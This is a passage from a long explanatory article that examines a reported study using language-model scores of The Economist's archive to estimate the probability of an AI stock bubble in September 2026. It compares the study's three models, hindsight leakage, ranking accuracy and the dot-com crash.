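The two curves agree for an average month but differ by 29 percentage points for an extreme one. Most of the historical months lie near the middle of the curve, so they provide little information about its top. A reading of 97 per cent therefore depends heavily on a slope that the economists can estimate only from the few episodes in which the factor was very high.

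*A three-step machine learning approach to predict market bubbles with financial news* (2025) follows a similar procedure but labels bubble periods using a statistical test on prices. It then scores the financial news and trains a classifier to predict the bubble periods from the scores.

Grotteria and his co-authors may not have used logistic regression. Another standard method assumes that the market switches between a calm state and an excited one, and estimates the probability of the excited state from the scores alone. With that method, the economists would need the 22 episodes only to check that the excited state corresponds to bubbles, so the episodes would be a more independent test of the index. But 97 per cent would then mean only that September 2026 almost certainly belonged to the excited state, not that 97 per cent of such months in the past had been bubble months.

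### The other two models

The other two models weight the scores differently and give a probability of about 40 per cent. The coverage does not identify them, but economists commonly compare a dynamic factor model with two simpler methods.

One is an equal-weighted average of the signs. For the three months in the first table, it gives 0.4, 0.83 and 1.6, which logistic regression can convert into probabilities as it does with the factor. An average has no loadings to estimate, so there is no risk of fitting them to noise in the data. But it gives a useless sign as much weight as a good one, and it ignores previous months.

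The other applies logistic regression directly to the separate scores:

probability of a bubble = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃))

This method chooses the weights that best separate bubble months from normal ones, whether or not the signs move together. Suppose journalists write about speculation all the time but mention regulatory warnings mainly during bubbles. The regression might then give speculation a weight of 0.2, valuation worries 0.5 and regulatory warnings 1.0, with *a* at −2.5. The probabilities for the three months would then be 13, 14 and 48 per cent. The dynamic factor model, using the first of the two curves above, gives 18, 35 and 64 per cent for the same articles.

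The regression could overfit, meaning it matches quirks of the past that will not recur. With a dozen signs and only 22 episodes, some signs will by luck appear to predict bubbles. If regulators happened to be vocal before several of the bubbles, the regression will give weight to their warnings and underestimate the danger in a boom that regulators welcome.

Persistence could explain part of the gap between 97 and 40 per cent. If the scores in the example stay at their month 3 levels, the equal-weighted average stays at 1.6 and the regression at 48 per cent. But the estimated factor rises from 1.28 to 1.51 in month 4 and 1.60 in month 5, and eventually reaches 1.67, which raises the probability from 64 to 79 per cent. After several years of articles about an AI bubble, a model that takes earlier months into account could give a much higher reading than one that treats each month separately.

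That memory helps when a bubble lasts for years, as bubbles usually do, because a high reading last month is evidence about this month. But prices can also fall back to a reasonable level within a few months, and a slow-moving factor would then keep signaling a bubble after it had ended.

### From 2013 to September 2026

The archive reportedly ends in 2013. Sputnik reports that the economists built the index from the 1843–2013 articles and extended it nearly 13 years to September 2026, the month the study is famous for. Sputnik does not explain how they extended it.

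Running the dynamic factor model forward from December 2013 cannot by itself have produced the index for September 2026. With no new scores, each month's forecast of the factor is φ times the previous one. After 153 months, less than a thousandth of the December 2013 value remains if φ is 0.95, and only about a fifth remains even if φ is 0.99. The forecast would have drifted back towards the historical average and would contain no information about AI.

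The September reading must therefore use newer evidence, most likely later articles from *The Economist*. Grotteria said the question is whether journalists are warning louder than usual and added, "Right now, they are," which he could know only from recent journalism. But the coverage does not establish which texts the economists used, or whether they came from the same magazine.

The choice matters because the website carries newsletters, short daily updates and podcast summaries that the printed magazine doesn't. A digital archive may also leave out the pages of market data that a scanned one includes. If online articles are more opinionated, the average score will rise when the source changes, even if the journalists are no more worried than before.

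Economists can correct for a change of source if the old and new sources cover some of the same years. Suppose they score both versions of the magazine for 2010–13 and find an average of 0.30 for the print articles and 0.36 for the online ones. They could then subtract 0.06 from every later online score, so a reading of 0.48 in 2026 would become 0.42. This works only if the gap between the sources stays constant, which becomes less plausible over time.

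They also have to decide whether to re-estimate the models with the newer articles. If they keep the loadings and the probability curve estimated from data up to 2013, they can test the index on the years since then, which could not have influenced those estimates. Re-estimating would let them account for changes in how journalists write, but they would lose that test.

### Which market the index measures

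The Intellectualist, 中财网 and the French technology site Developpez, in *Une étude estime à 97 % la probabilité que les actions liées*, all describe the 97 per cent as the probability that AI shares were in a bubble. However, the filter that Wilkins describes kept articles about financial markets in general. Unless the economists added a step to select articles about AI, the index measures how speculative markets as a whole seemed to the magazine's journalists.

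Suppose the magazine publishes 240 financial articles in a month. Thirty are about AI shares and score 0.8, while the other 210 score 0.2, so the average is 0.275. If the 30 were about Chinese property instead, the average would be the same. To find out which market is causing the rise, someone has to read the articles or have a language model sort them by subject. In 2026 the cause is almost certainly AI, which has dominated financial news, but that conclusion relies on general knowledge rather than the index.

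An index based only on articles about AI shares would have almost no history, because few such articles existed before 2023. The economists would have to compare it with articles about earlier technology booms, such as railways in 1845 and internet companies in 1999, and only a few of the 22 episodes were technology booms.

The study covers ten countries, so it could have one index for the world or a separate one for each country. If the 22 episodes lasted three years each and never overlapped, a single world index would have 792 bubble months out of about 2,040, or 39 per cent. With ten separate indexes, it would be 792 out of 20,400 country-months, or 4 per cent. A reading of 40 per cent would therefore be close to the base rate for a world index, but about ten times the base rate for separate indexes. Since EFN put the 40 per cent readings far above the historical average, the base rate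 is probably well below 39 per cent. That could be because the study has separate indexes for each country, because the episodes overlap, or because they were shorter than three years.

### Hindsight leakage

Hindsight leakage occurs when a language model's information about later events affects the score it gives an article. The model's training text includes thousands of later accounts of the dot-com crash. It may therefore rate a mildly sceptical 1999 article about internet shares as a serious warning because it associates the companies in it with bankruptcy. The index would then appear to have detected the bubble from the journalism of the time, even though the score partly reflected later accounts of the crash.

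Suproteem Sarkar and Keyon Vafa demonstrated the problem in a 2024 paper, *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*. They gave a model transcripts of late-2019 calls between companies and investors and asked it to list the risks the companies faced. Some of its answers mentioned a pandemic, which nobody on the calls could have foreseen.

Telling the language model to ignore what it knows about later events does not work reliably. Removing names and dates works better, though a capable model can often work out the period from the remaining details, such as a description of a company that sells books over the internet and has never made a profit.

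A more thorough solution is to use a language model that was not trained on any later text. Sarkar built a family of such models, StoriesLM, from old American newspapers, adding one year of articles at a time. Songrun He and three co-authors (2026) trained a series of "chronologically consistent" models, each on text available up to a given date. These models are smaller than the leading ones and less capable at interpreting text, and too little text from before 1845 survives to train a good one for the railway mania.

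Economists can also test a model on events after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends, so that hindsight cannot help it. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) gave GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, headlines published after its cutoff and asked whether the news was good or bad for each company's shares. Portfolios based on its answers matched the market's initial reaction on about 90 per cent of days, although prices moved too fast for anyone to profit from it. Share prices react to news every day, which provides thousands of tests. Bubbles take years to form and burst, so there may be no completed bubble after the cutoff of any language model good enough to score the archive.

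Leland Bybee, a financial economist, developed an earlier method for generating economic expectations from old news and tested it for the same problem. He gave a language model articles from *The Wall Street Journal* published from 1984 onwards, and asked whether each one suggested that a quantity such as share prices or economic output would rise or fall. For each period, he then subtracted the share of articles pointing to a fall from the share pointing to a rise. If 120 of 300 articles pointed to a rise, 90 to a fall and 90 to neither, the result would be (120 − 90) / 300, or +0.10.

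Bybee compared the generated expectations with surveys of investors, company finance chiefs and professional forecasters taken at the time. The generated expectations followed the surveys closely and contained many of the same errors. For instance, the language model reacted too little to news about the economy, as professional forecasters tend to do. If the model had been using its knowledge of what happened later, it should have made better forecasts than the people did. The match with the surveys persisted when Bybee repeated the comparison with articles published after the model's training period.

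No such surveys exist for most of the period the bubble index covers, so nobody can check the scores for 1845 against what investors believed. The average probability does, however, provide evidence similar to Bybee's. A language model that had memorised the date of every crash and freely used those dates would give low probabilities in quiet years, and its average would be close to the true frequency of 5.7 per cent. The actual average of about 20 per cent suggests that the model was not simply recalling the outcomes. But recall could still have had a smaller effect, slightly raising the probabilities before the famous crashes when they were already too high throughout.

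The coverage does not mention any safeguard the economists used. If hindsight leaked into the scores, it probably affected the historical readings more than the one for September 2026, since nobody yet knew how the AI boom would end. Suppose that articles in normal months score 0.3 and articles in past bubbles would score 0.5 on wording alone, but hindsight raises them to 0.7. An equally worried article in 2026 would score 0.5, only halfway to the level of a past bubble, and the index would understate the resemblance. The index could also overstate it, because a language model trained on text from 2025 and 2026, which includes a great deal of commentary calling AI a bubble, may find signs of one in an article that merely reports a company's plans for a data centre.

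## How well the index recognises past bubbles

The economists' main test measures the index's ranking accuracy, which is how often a random bubble month has a higher reading than a random normal month. Techkoll gives the result as 74 per cent.

Suppose three bubble months have readings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four normal months have readings of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each bubble month with each normal month gives 12 pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all four normal readings, the 0.6 is higher than three of them, and the 0.3 is higher than two. The bubble month therefore has the higher reading in 9 of the 12 pairs, a ranking accuracy of 75 per cent.

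中财网 instead describes the 74 per cent as the share of bubble periods in which the index gave a correct signal. It cannot be a share of the 22 episodes, because 16 out of 22 is 73 per cent and 17 out of 22 is 77 per cent. It could be a share of bubble months, but then it would mean little without the number of false alarms, since an index that signalled a bubble every month would score 100 per cent. Ranking accuracy accounts for false alarms, because high readings in normal months lower it.

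Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the readings. Halving every probability would leave it unchanged, so a good score is not evidence that a reading of 97 per cent, or 40 per cent, is correct. The coverage does not specify which of the three models scored 74 per cent.

The large number of comparisons makes the result look more precise than it is. If the 22 episodes lasted three years each, there would be almost a million pairs of months. A standard formula that treats all the months as independent gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 72 to 76 per cent. Counting each bubble as one observation, and the normal months as 35 (one for every three years), widens the interval to about 60 to 88 per cent. The index would still be better than guessing, but it could be anywhere from slightly useful to very good.

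### The dot-com bubble and the missed episodes

The index did better on the dot-com bubble, with a reported figure of 94 per cent. This is probably the ranking accuracy for that episode, although Wilkins presents it as the probability of a bubble in the period before the crash. 中财网 reports that the index was more accurate for the dot-com bubble than its overall 74 per cent, and Sputnik gives the dynamic factor model's probability at the peak as 92 per cent. Wilkins could still be right if the probability was slightly higher a few months before the peak, and the coverage is not detailed enough to tell.

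If 94 per cent is a ranking accuracy, the average month of the dot-com bubble had a higher reading than 94 per cent of normal months. That is a strong result, but it comes from a single episode, which was one of the most heavily reported in history.

The economists, quoted by Wilkins, write that the index "successfully identifies many historical bubble episodes", which suggests that it missed some. None of the coverage mentions a specific miss. The three successes the economists name are the dot-com bubble, the savings and loan crisis and the housing boom, all of which were American and took place after 1980. The index may have done equally well on older and foreign bubbles, but the coverage does not confirm this.

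Very different results in individual episodes can produce the same overall figure of 74 per cent. If the episodes are equally long, the overall ranking accuracy is the average of the figures for each one.

| Ranking accuracy in individual episodes | Overall |
|---|---|
| 74% in all 22 | 74% |
| 82% in 18 and 40% in 4 | 74% |
| 94% in 12 and 50% in 10 | 74% |

In the middle row, the magazine sounded calmer during four of the bubbles than in a typical normal month. In the bottom row, the index is excellent for 12 bubbles and no better than chance for the other 10. Anyone using it in 2026 would then need to know which group the AI boom resembles, which the overall figure would not show. The economists could answer much of this by publishing the ranking accuracy for each bubble.

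### What a high reading means

Ranking accuracy describes pairs of months, but an investor wants to know how likely it is that the current month is part of a bubble. The following illustration converts ranking accuracy into that probability. It uses three assumptions, none of them from the study: readings in normal months follow a bell-shaped (normal) curve, readings in bubble months follow another such curve with the same spread, and 20 per cent of all months are bubble months.

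Let *d* be the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The difference between a random bubble reading and a random normal one then has an average of *d* and a standard deviation of √2, so

ranking accuracy = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve below a given value. Φ equals 0.74 at 0.643, so *d* is 0.643 × 1.414, or about 0.91. The two curves overlap a great deal, and many normal months have higher readings than the average bubble month.

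About 2.3 per cent of normal months and 13.8 per cent of bubble months have readings at least two standard deviations above the normal average. If 200 of every 1,000 months are bubble months, readings that high occur in 28 bubble months and 18 normal months, so about 60 per cent of them occur in bubble months. The table gives the results for other thresholds and for a base rate of 5 per cent.

| Standard deviations above the normal average | Normal months that reach it | Bubble months that reach it | Chance of a bubble if 20% of months are bubble months | Chance if 5% are |
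|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0 | 50% | 82% | 29% | 8% |
| At least 1 | 16% | 46% | 42% | 13% |
| At least 2 | 2.3% | 14% | 60% | 24% |
| At least 3 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 77% | 42% |

A high threshold makes each warning more reliable, but it misses most bubbles. At two standard deviations, 86 per cent of bubble months pass without a warning.

The base rate of bubble months matters as much as the threshold. *Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015) calls bubbles "extremely rare events", and Goetzmann and colleagues later reached the same conclusion in a study of US shares. Both studies count only booms that ended in a crash, so a definition based on expected income could classify more months as bubbles. But if the true base rate is 5 per cent, a reading two standard deviations above average probably comes from a normal month.

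The same assumptions give the probability for an exact reading. At *x* standard deviations above the normal average, the odds of a bubble are

0.25 × e^(0.91*x* − 0.41)

where 0.25 is the ratio of bubble months to normal ones (20 to 80). At *x* = 2 the odds are about even. This is lower than the 60 per cent in the table because "at least two" includes more extreme readings. A probability of 40 per cent requires a reading about 1.5 standard deviations above average, which is unusual but happens every few years. A probability of 97 per cent requires one 5.8 standard deviations above average, which would practically never occur in 170 years, with or without a bubble.

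An index with a ranking accuracy of 74 per cent should therefore rarely justify near-certainty. The dynamic factor model may be much better than that at separating bubbles from normal months. At 94 per cent accuracy, for instance, *d* is 2.2 and a reading of 3.3 standard deviations is enough for a 97 per cent probability. Real readings during bubbles may also be extreme more often than a normal curve allows, but if neither is true, 97 per cent is too high.

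### Crying wolf

The study's finding about false alarms concerns crashes rather than bubbles. On average, the magazine's articles implied a 20 per cent chance of a major crash within six months, but the actual frequency was 5.7 per cent. The reports do not specify how large a fall counts as major. If the economists measured one market monthly, a major crash followed within six months in about 116 of the 2,040 months. Each crash would account for the six months before it, which suggests around 19 separate crashes, or one every nine years.

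Roush quotes Nangle's remark that warnings were "present every month of the 170-year period", so the presence of a warning in *The Economist* is not informative by itself. Any useful signal has to come from changes in the number and strength of warnings.

Suppose the press has two tones over 1,000 months:

| Tone of coverage | Months | Chance of a crash implied by the press | Months followed by a crash | Actual frequency |
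|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 800 | 15% | 24 | 3% |
| Louder than usual | 200 | 40% | 33 | 16.5% |
| All months | 1,000 | 20% | 57 | 5.7% |

The averages match those in the study, and the press exaggerates the risk in both tones. A reader could still learn a lot from the change in tone alone, because the actual risk rises from 3 to 16.5 per cent when the coverage gets louder. Calibration would correct the stated probabilities by replacing 15 per cent with 3 and 40 per cent with 16.5.

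A press whose warnings are worthless could produce the same averages. If crashes followed 5.7 per cent of months with the usual level of alarm and 5.7 per cent of months with more, the bottom row would be identical. The crying-wolf result therefore shows that readers should not take the level of alarm literally, but not that changes in alarm are informative. The evidence that changes are informative is the 74 per cent result, which measures how well the index picks out bubble months. The coverage gives no equivalent figure for crashes.

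Press comparisons with past crashes may explain the constant alarm. In a paper on investors' beliefs about crashes, Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller point out that most people experience only a handful of extreme market shocks, so they rely heavily on past events to judge how likely another one is, and the financial press is an important source of that history. An article that compares a routine fall with 1929 reminds readers of a real crash but adds no evidence about the current market. Such comparisons would raise the implied probability in every decade, and would tend to become more common after a crash, when the memory is fresh and prices have already fallen.

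### Readings above 40 to 50 per cent

Sputnik reports that whenever the index rose above 40 to 50 per cent, a crash followed. This claim appears nowhere else in the coverage, and Sputnik does not say how many cases it covers, which model was used or how soon a crash had to follow to count.

A perfect record over a few cases is weak evidence. If the true success rate were only 55 per cent, five out of five warnings would still come true about 5 per cent of the time, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Ten out of ten would have the same chance if the true rate were 74 per cent. Only separate episodes count as cases, so if the index stayed above 50 per cent for 40 months before a single crash, that would be one success, not 40.

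The time limit matters even more, because every market crashes eventually. The next table shows how often a crash would follow a warning issued at random if a major crash had a 5.7 per cent chance of starting in any six-month period, regardless of what happened before.

| Time allowed | Chance that a crash follows a random warning | Chance that one follows all of five random warnings |
|---|---|---|
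| 6 months | 5.7% | Less than 0.001% |
| 1 year | 11% | 0.002% |
| 5 years | 44% | 1.7% |
| 10 years | 69% | 16% |
| 20 years | 90% | 60% |

Five successes out of five within a year would be impressive. With no time limit, a random number generator would do just as well.

The claim also depends on which model it refers to. The September 2026 reading is far above the threshold in the dynamic factor model, but in the other two it is about 40 per cent, which is at the bottom of the range and would be excluded by a threshold of 50.

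The threshold may come from the same data. Suppose an index peaked at 90, 70 and 55 per cent before three crashes, and at 45 per cent in a year when nothing happened. Anyone who knows the outcomes can set the threshold at 50 and report a perfect record. Any index has a threshold with no false alarms if a crash followed its highest reading. A fair test would fix the threshold first, then apply it to episodes that weren't used to choose it.

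This claim is somewhat at odds with what the probabilities mean. If the index is well calibrated, more than half of the months with a reading of 45 per cent are normal months. If a crash followed every month with that reading, then crashes reliably followed even when there was no bubble. The most likely explanations are that the readings are too low in this range, that the time limit is generous, or that the index was often high during crashes that had already begun.

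### Forecasting the Nasdaq

中财网 also reports that the index reduced the error in forecasts of the Nasdaq's return over the next 12 months by 11 per cent. This result is closer to what Fama asked for because it links a measurement taken while prices are high to the returns that follow. The report does not specify whether the 11 per cent refers to squared errors or which forecast the economists used as a benchmark, though the usual choice is the average past return.

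Economists normally square forecast errors before averaging them, so that large errors count for more. Suppose forecasts based on the average past return have a typical error of 25 percentage points, which is roughly right for the Nasdaq. Cutting the squared error by 11 per cent, from 625 to 556, would reduce the typical error to 23.6 points. If the 11 per cent refers to the typical error instead, that error would fall to 22.3 points. An investor would hardly notice either improvement in a single year, but share returns are so hard to forecast that either would be a good result by the standards of the field.

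The Nasdaq began only in 1971, so this test covers a small part of the archive and few of the 22 episodes. Over the 42 full calendar years from 1972 to 2013, an average squared error of 625 adds up to 26,250, so an 11 per cent improvement is a reduction of about 2,900. In 2000 the Nasdaq fell 39 per cent, so a forecast of a 12 per cent gain, close to its long-run average, was wrong by 51 points, for a squared error of 2,601. Forecasting that one year perfectly would account for 90 per cent of the improvement.

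Timing also matters a lot. Suppose one forecaster predicts 12 per cent every year, and another, worried about a bubble, predicts zero from 1998 to 2002.

| Year | Nasdaq return | Squared error, forecast of 12% | Squared error, forecast of 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | +40% | 784 | 1,600 |
| 1999 | +86% | 5,476 | 7,396 |
| 2000 | −39% | 2,601 | 1,521 |
| 2001 | −21% | 1,089 | 441 |
| 2002 | −32% | 1,936 | 1,024 |
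| Total | | 11,886 | 11,982 |

The worried forecaster is right about three terrible years but warns two years too early, so the total error is still slightly larger. An index that recognises a bubble from its first months would therefore tend to make poor 12-month forecasts. If the index really reduced the error by 11 per cent, its readings must have been highest near the peak, or the economists must have fitted the forecasts already knowing about the crash.

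The coverage does not establish whether the forecasts used only data available at the time. To forecast returns from the index, economists estimate how strongly high readings have predicted low returns in the past. If they use data from the whole period, the estimate behind the forecast of the 2000–02 crash already reflects that crash. An economist using only the data available in December 1999 would have seen the Nasdaq gain 22 per cent in 1997, 40 per cent in 1998 and 86 per cent in 1999. If the index was high throughout those years, high readings would have appeared to predict rising share prices.

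Many earlier results failed once researchers made this distinction. In 2008 Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal retested well-known predictors of US share returns, including dividend yields and interest rates, and found that most would not have helped an investor who had only the information available at the time. The 11 per cent figure is promising if the index passed a test of this kind, but it is much weaker evidence if it describes a relationship fitted to the full period.

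### Testing on unseen episodes

Similar doubts apply to the 74 per cent ranking accuracy. The coverage does not mention whether the economists held out any episode when they fitted the models. Without held-out tests, the figure partly measures how well the models fit the episodes used to build them.

The effect can be large with so few bubbles. If a regression combined ten signs unrelated to bubbles, and the archive amounted to 22 independent bubble periods and 35 normal ones, its ranking accuracy on the periods used to fit it would average roughly 74 per cent by luck. On new periods it would average 50 per cent. With three unrelated signs, accuracy on the original periods would be a little over 60 per cent.

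The signs in the study are surely better than meaningless, since worries about valuations are obviously connected with bubbles. The dynamic factor model is also less exposed to this problem, because its standard form doesn't use the list of bubbles to estimate the loadings. The 74 per cent is therefore more trustworthy if it comes from that model than if it comes from a regression on the separate signs.

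Holding out episodes would not make the test fully independent. The economists knew the history of all 22 bubbles when they chose which signs of speculation to look for, and the standard list of signs comes from descriptions of those bubbles. Holding out episodes would not remove hindsight leakage either, because the language model's training text would still include accounts of the held-out episode.

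The years after 2013 could provide a cleaner test, as long as the economists did not refit their models to them. They could count how often the index was high between 2014 and the start of the AI boom, and check what happened to shares afterwards. Ranking accuracy would be hard to calculate because economists disagree about which of those months belonged to a bubble, but the crashes and 12-month returns are not in dispute.

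## The September 2026 reading beside March 2000

The coverage gives readings for both dates from only one of the study's three models.

| Model | March 2000 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic factor model | 92% | 97% |
| Second model | Not reported | About 40% |
| Third model | Not reported | About 40% |

Sputnik is the only outlet to report the 92 per cent figure, and it describes 97 per cent as the most pessimistic estimate rather than an academic consensus. 中财网 reports that the September reading matched or exceeded the one at the dot-com peak, which is true of the dynamic factor model but unknown for the other two.

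The other two models' missing March 2000 values could change how the 40 per cent readings should be interpreted. If those values were about 20 per cent, all three models' readings would indicate that *The Economist*'s coverage suggested a bubble more strongly in 2026 than in March 2000. If they were about 80 per cent, two of the three readings would be far lower for the AI boom than for the dot-com peak. Sputnik reports that several indicators had approached or exceeded their dot-com levels. If "indicators" means the three readings, at least one was probably below its March 2000 value, but the wording is too vague to be sure.

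### What journalists were writing about

None of the coverage identifies which scores rose. According to Techkoll's summary, the economists' explanation is that AI shares have risen quickly while companies spend heavily on data centres. They see a risk that speculative expectations as well as fundamentals are driving valuations.

*The Economist* has made a similar case. Turnbull, in *What happens if/when the AI bubble bursts*, paraphrases its estimate that the leading AI firms had total annual revenue of $50 billion, about 2 per cent of the investment in new data centres. Turnbull gives that investment as $2.9 billion, but 2 per cent is right only if the figure is $2.9 trillion. An article like this would probably score highly for valuation worries. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because it sets one year's revenue against several years of investment, and a data centre earns money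 for years after it opens.

Officials also issued many warnings. Hours after the Bank of England's warning in October 2025, International Monetary Fund (IMF) head Kristalina Georgieva said financial conditions could "turn abruptly", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Financial institutions sound a warning over AI bubble*.

The score for regulatory warnings would probably have been lower in March 2000 even if officials had been just as worried, because fewer of them had the job of warning in public. The IMF's regular report on global financial stability began in 2002, and the Bank of England set up its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, after the 2008 crisis. Some of the rise in this score since 2000 could come from new institutions rather than a more dangerous market.

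*Is AI a bubble?* (Henrikh, 2026), a post on X, recounts that in mid-September Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, and CNBC reported that the warning had made investors anxious. Articles about that anxiety could have raised September's scores, although the original concern was the technology's safety and not its price. Readings for July and August would help show whether the scores jumped in one month or rose steadily, but the coverage gives only September's.

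### Why the models disagree

A probability of 97 per cent means odds of about 32 to 1 in favour of a bubble, and 40 per cent means odds of 3 to 2 against. The odds differ by a factor of almost 50, although all three models start from the same article scores.

Part of the gap probably comes from the dynamic factor model's memory of earlier months. Another possible cause is the slope of the curve that turns each model's score into a probability. On the logistic curve in the previous example, with *a* at −2, a factor of 2.74 gives 97 per cent if *b* is 2 but only 40 per cent if *b* is 0.58. Two models could therefore give September's coverage the same score and still report 97 and 40 per cent if past bubbles stood out clearly from normal months in one model and only slightly in the other.

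The March 2000 values would help to tell these explanations apart. If the two lower models never rose much above 40 per cent, even at the height of the dot-com bubble, then 40 per cent is near the top of their range and the models differ mostly in scale. But if they reached 80 or 90 per cent in 2000, they can produce high readings, and September's articles must have lacked something that weighs heavily in their scores.

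A reader who wants a single number has several reasonable ways to get one.

| Method | Probability of a bubble |
|---|---|
| Median of the three readings | 40% |
| Average of the three readings | 59% |
| Average of the logarithms of the odds, converted back | 71% |
| Dynamic factor model alone | 97% |

Averaging the logarithms gives more weight to a nearly certain model, which makes sense only if the near-certainty is justified. Taking the median treats the two lower readings as a majority, but they are not independent, because all three models use the same articles and two similar methods tend to give similar answers. Choosing the model that best recognised bubbles it had not been fitted to would be better, but the coverage does not include those results.

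Some experts' estimates fall within this range. 中财网 reports that Owen Lamont, a fund manager and former finance professor, recently raised his probability that US shares were in a bubble to 70 per cent. He had previously not thought there was an AI bubble. However, his estimate covers the whole US market, and he may have been responding to the fall in prices.

### Five points near the top of the scale

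Between 92 and 97 per cent, the chance that there was no bubble falls from 8 to 3 per cent, and the odds of a bubble rise from 11.5 to 1 to about 32 to 1. The same five-point difference between 50 and 55 per cent would raise the odds only from even to about 1.2 to 1.

But the size of the gap depends heavily on the probability curve. If *a* is −2 and *b* is 2, readings of 92 and 97 per cent correspond to factors of 2.22 and 2.74. In the table, those factors stay the same and only the slope changes.

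| Slope, *b* | March 2000 | September 2026 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 79% | 89% | 10 |
| 2 | 92% | 97% | 5 |
| 3 | 99.1% | 99.8% | 0.7 |

September 2026 is higher than March 2000 in every row, so the order of the two months is more reliable than the size of the difference. The order is still uncertain because the model only estimates the factor. If each month's estimate has a standard error of 0.3, the difference of 0.52 has a standard error of 0.42, and there is about an 11 per cent chance that March 2000 was actually higher.

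Changes in the press could also explain some of the gap. With the loadings in the earlier example, a lasting 0.5 increase in the regulatory warnings score alone would raise a reading from 92 per cent to about 94. Hindsight leakage, however, could hide part of any real increase.

The historical record is far too short to show whether a bubble is more common at a reading of 97 per cent than at 92. By the usual statistical standards, economists would need roughly 300 independent cases at each level, and they have only 22 episodes. It is reasonable to conclude that the dynamic factor model puts both months in the same extreme range, but not that AI shares were more likely to be in a bubble in September 2026 than technology shares were in March 2000.

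A higher probability would not mean a bigger bubble. For example, there could be overwhelming evidence that one share is overpriced by 30 per cent, but only mixed evidence that another is worth just a quarter of its price.

### The Nasdaq after March 2000

The Nasdaq closed at 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000 and at 1,114.11 on 9 October 2002, a fall of 77.9 per cent. Writers who give the figure as 77 per cent have probably dropped the decimal. They may instead have used the close of 1,139.90 on 4 October 2002, three trading days before the low, which makes the fall 77.4 per cent.

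Вильтовский, in *Учёные подсчитали, насколько близко рынок ИИ подошёл к краху*, repeats the 77 per cent fall and an estimated loss of $5 trillion in market value, but dates the burst to 2002, by which time most of the fall had already happened. Krugman (2026), in *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, puts the fall at 70 per cent, which is too low for the full decline.

Rounding the fall to 77 per cent understates the gain needed to reverse it, which was 353 per cent rather than 335 per cent. The Nasdaq did not close above its 2000 peak until 23 April 2015, more than 15 years later. US consumer prices had risen by about 38 per cent by then, so the index was still about 28 per cent below its peak in real terms, excluding dividends.

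Two large rallies interrupted the fall.

| Date | Nasdaq close | Below the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2000 | 5,049 | 0% |
| 23 May 2000 | 3,165 | 37% |
| 1 September 2000 | 4,234 | 16% |
| 21 September 2001 | 1,423 | 72% |
| 4 January 2002 | 2,059 | 59% |
| 9 October 2002 | 1,114 | 78% |

Somebody who bought the index on 23 May 2000, after it had fallen by more than a third, was up 34 per cent by September but down 65 per cent by October 2002. In the summer of 2000, people could reasonably have thought the crash was over.

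The bubble index estimates how likely it is that prices are too high, not how far above fair value they are, so this history is not a forecast for AI shares. A 97 per cent probability of a bubble is compatible with a share price 25 per cent above fair value, which would have to fall by 20 per cent to reach it, and with a price four and a half times fair value, which would have to fall by 78 per cent.

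The size of the dot-com crash depended on the index. The S&P 500 fell by 49 per cent between 24 March 2000 and 9 October 2002, much less than the Nasdaq's 78 per cent, because it contained many companies in other industries whose shares had risen less. The US housing boom, another of the 22 episodes, ended with a 27 per cent fall in house prices. A prediction that AI shares will fall by 78 per cent therefore relies on one index from one episode.

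High readings have historically preceded lower returns on the Nasdaq over the next 12 to 24 months, according to EFN's account in Techkoll. This also falls short of evidence for a collapse, since lower returns could mean a gain of 3 per cent a year instead of 10. As with the 12-month forecasts, the result may depend largely on the crash of 2000–02.

Nor does the index give a date for any fall, as the economists themselves point out, according to Techkoll.

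### Profits, valuations and finance

Comparing the readings shows how similar the journalism was at the two dates. Companies' profits, share prices and sources of funding are a better guide to whether the markets were similar.

| Measure | Around 2000 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of the leading equipment supplier | Cisco: $18.9 billion in the year to July 2000 | Nvidia: $96.2 billion in one quarter (reported October 2026) |
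| Price of the S&P 500 relative to its average earnings over ten years | 44 (December 1999) | About 40 (October 2025) |
| Value of US shares relative to the size of the economy | A record at the time (March 2000) | Well above the 2000 peak (30 September 2026) |
| Technology companies' share of the S&P 500 | About a third (March 2000) | About 40% (October 2025) |
| US federal budget | Surplus of 2.3% of GDP (2000) | Deficit of more than 6% of GDP (2026) |

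Profits are the clearest difference. Jay Ritter, an economist who studies share offerings, counted 476 US companies that went public in 1999, and about three-quarters of them were losing money. Nvidia has a gross margin of 75 per cent, according to Henrikh. That leaves about $72 billion a quarter after the direct cost of its products, but before research, other running costs and tax.

But some companies in the dot-com bubble were highly profitable too. Cisco made the equipment that directs internet traffic, and in March 2000 it was briefly the world's most valuable company. It earned $2.7 billion in its 2000 financial year, and investors valued it at about 200 times that. Many of its customers were telecommunications companies with heavy debts. When they cut their spending, Cisco lost about $1 billion in its 2001 financial year. Its shares did not return to their 2000 high until December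 2025, when its annual profit was nearly four times what it had been in 2000.

Nvidia depends on its customers' investment in the same way. If cloud companies decide that they have enough data centres, its sales will fall even if people use AI more than ever. Its current profits are good evidence that the boom is real, but much weaker evidence that the profits will last. The difference in valuation may matter more, since a company valued at 30 times its profits has far less to lose if profits disappoint than one valued at 200 times.

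The two valuation measures in the table point in different directions. Krugman prefers the "Buffett indicator", named after the investor Warren Buffett, which divides the total market value of US shares by GDP. It requires no assumption about future demand for AI. Although it covers all shares, AI-related companies made up almost half of the S&P 500 just before the autumn fall and had caused most of the indicator's recent rise.

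The indicator can set a record without shares being more expensive relative to profits. If profits are 5 per cent of GDP and shares trade at 30 times profits, the total value of shares is 150 per cent of GDP. If profits rise to 9 per cent of GDP and shares trade at 22 times profits, the total is 198 per cent. Higher profits would then explain the whole increase. Prices could still fall if profits returned to a smaller share of the economy. But the bubble would be in expectations about profits, not in the price investors pay for each dollar of them.

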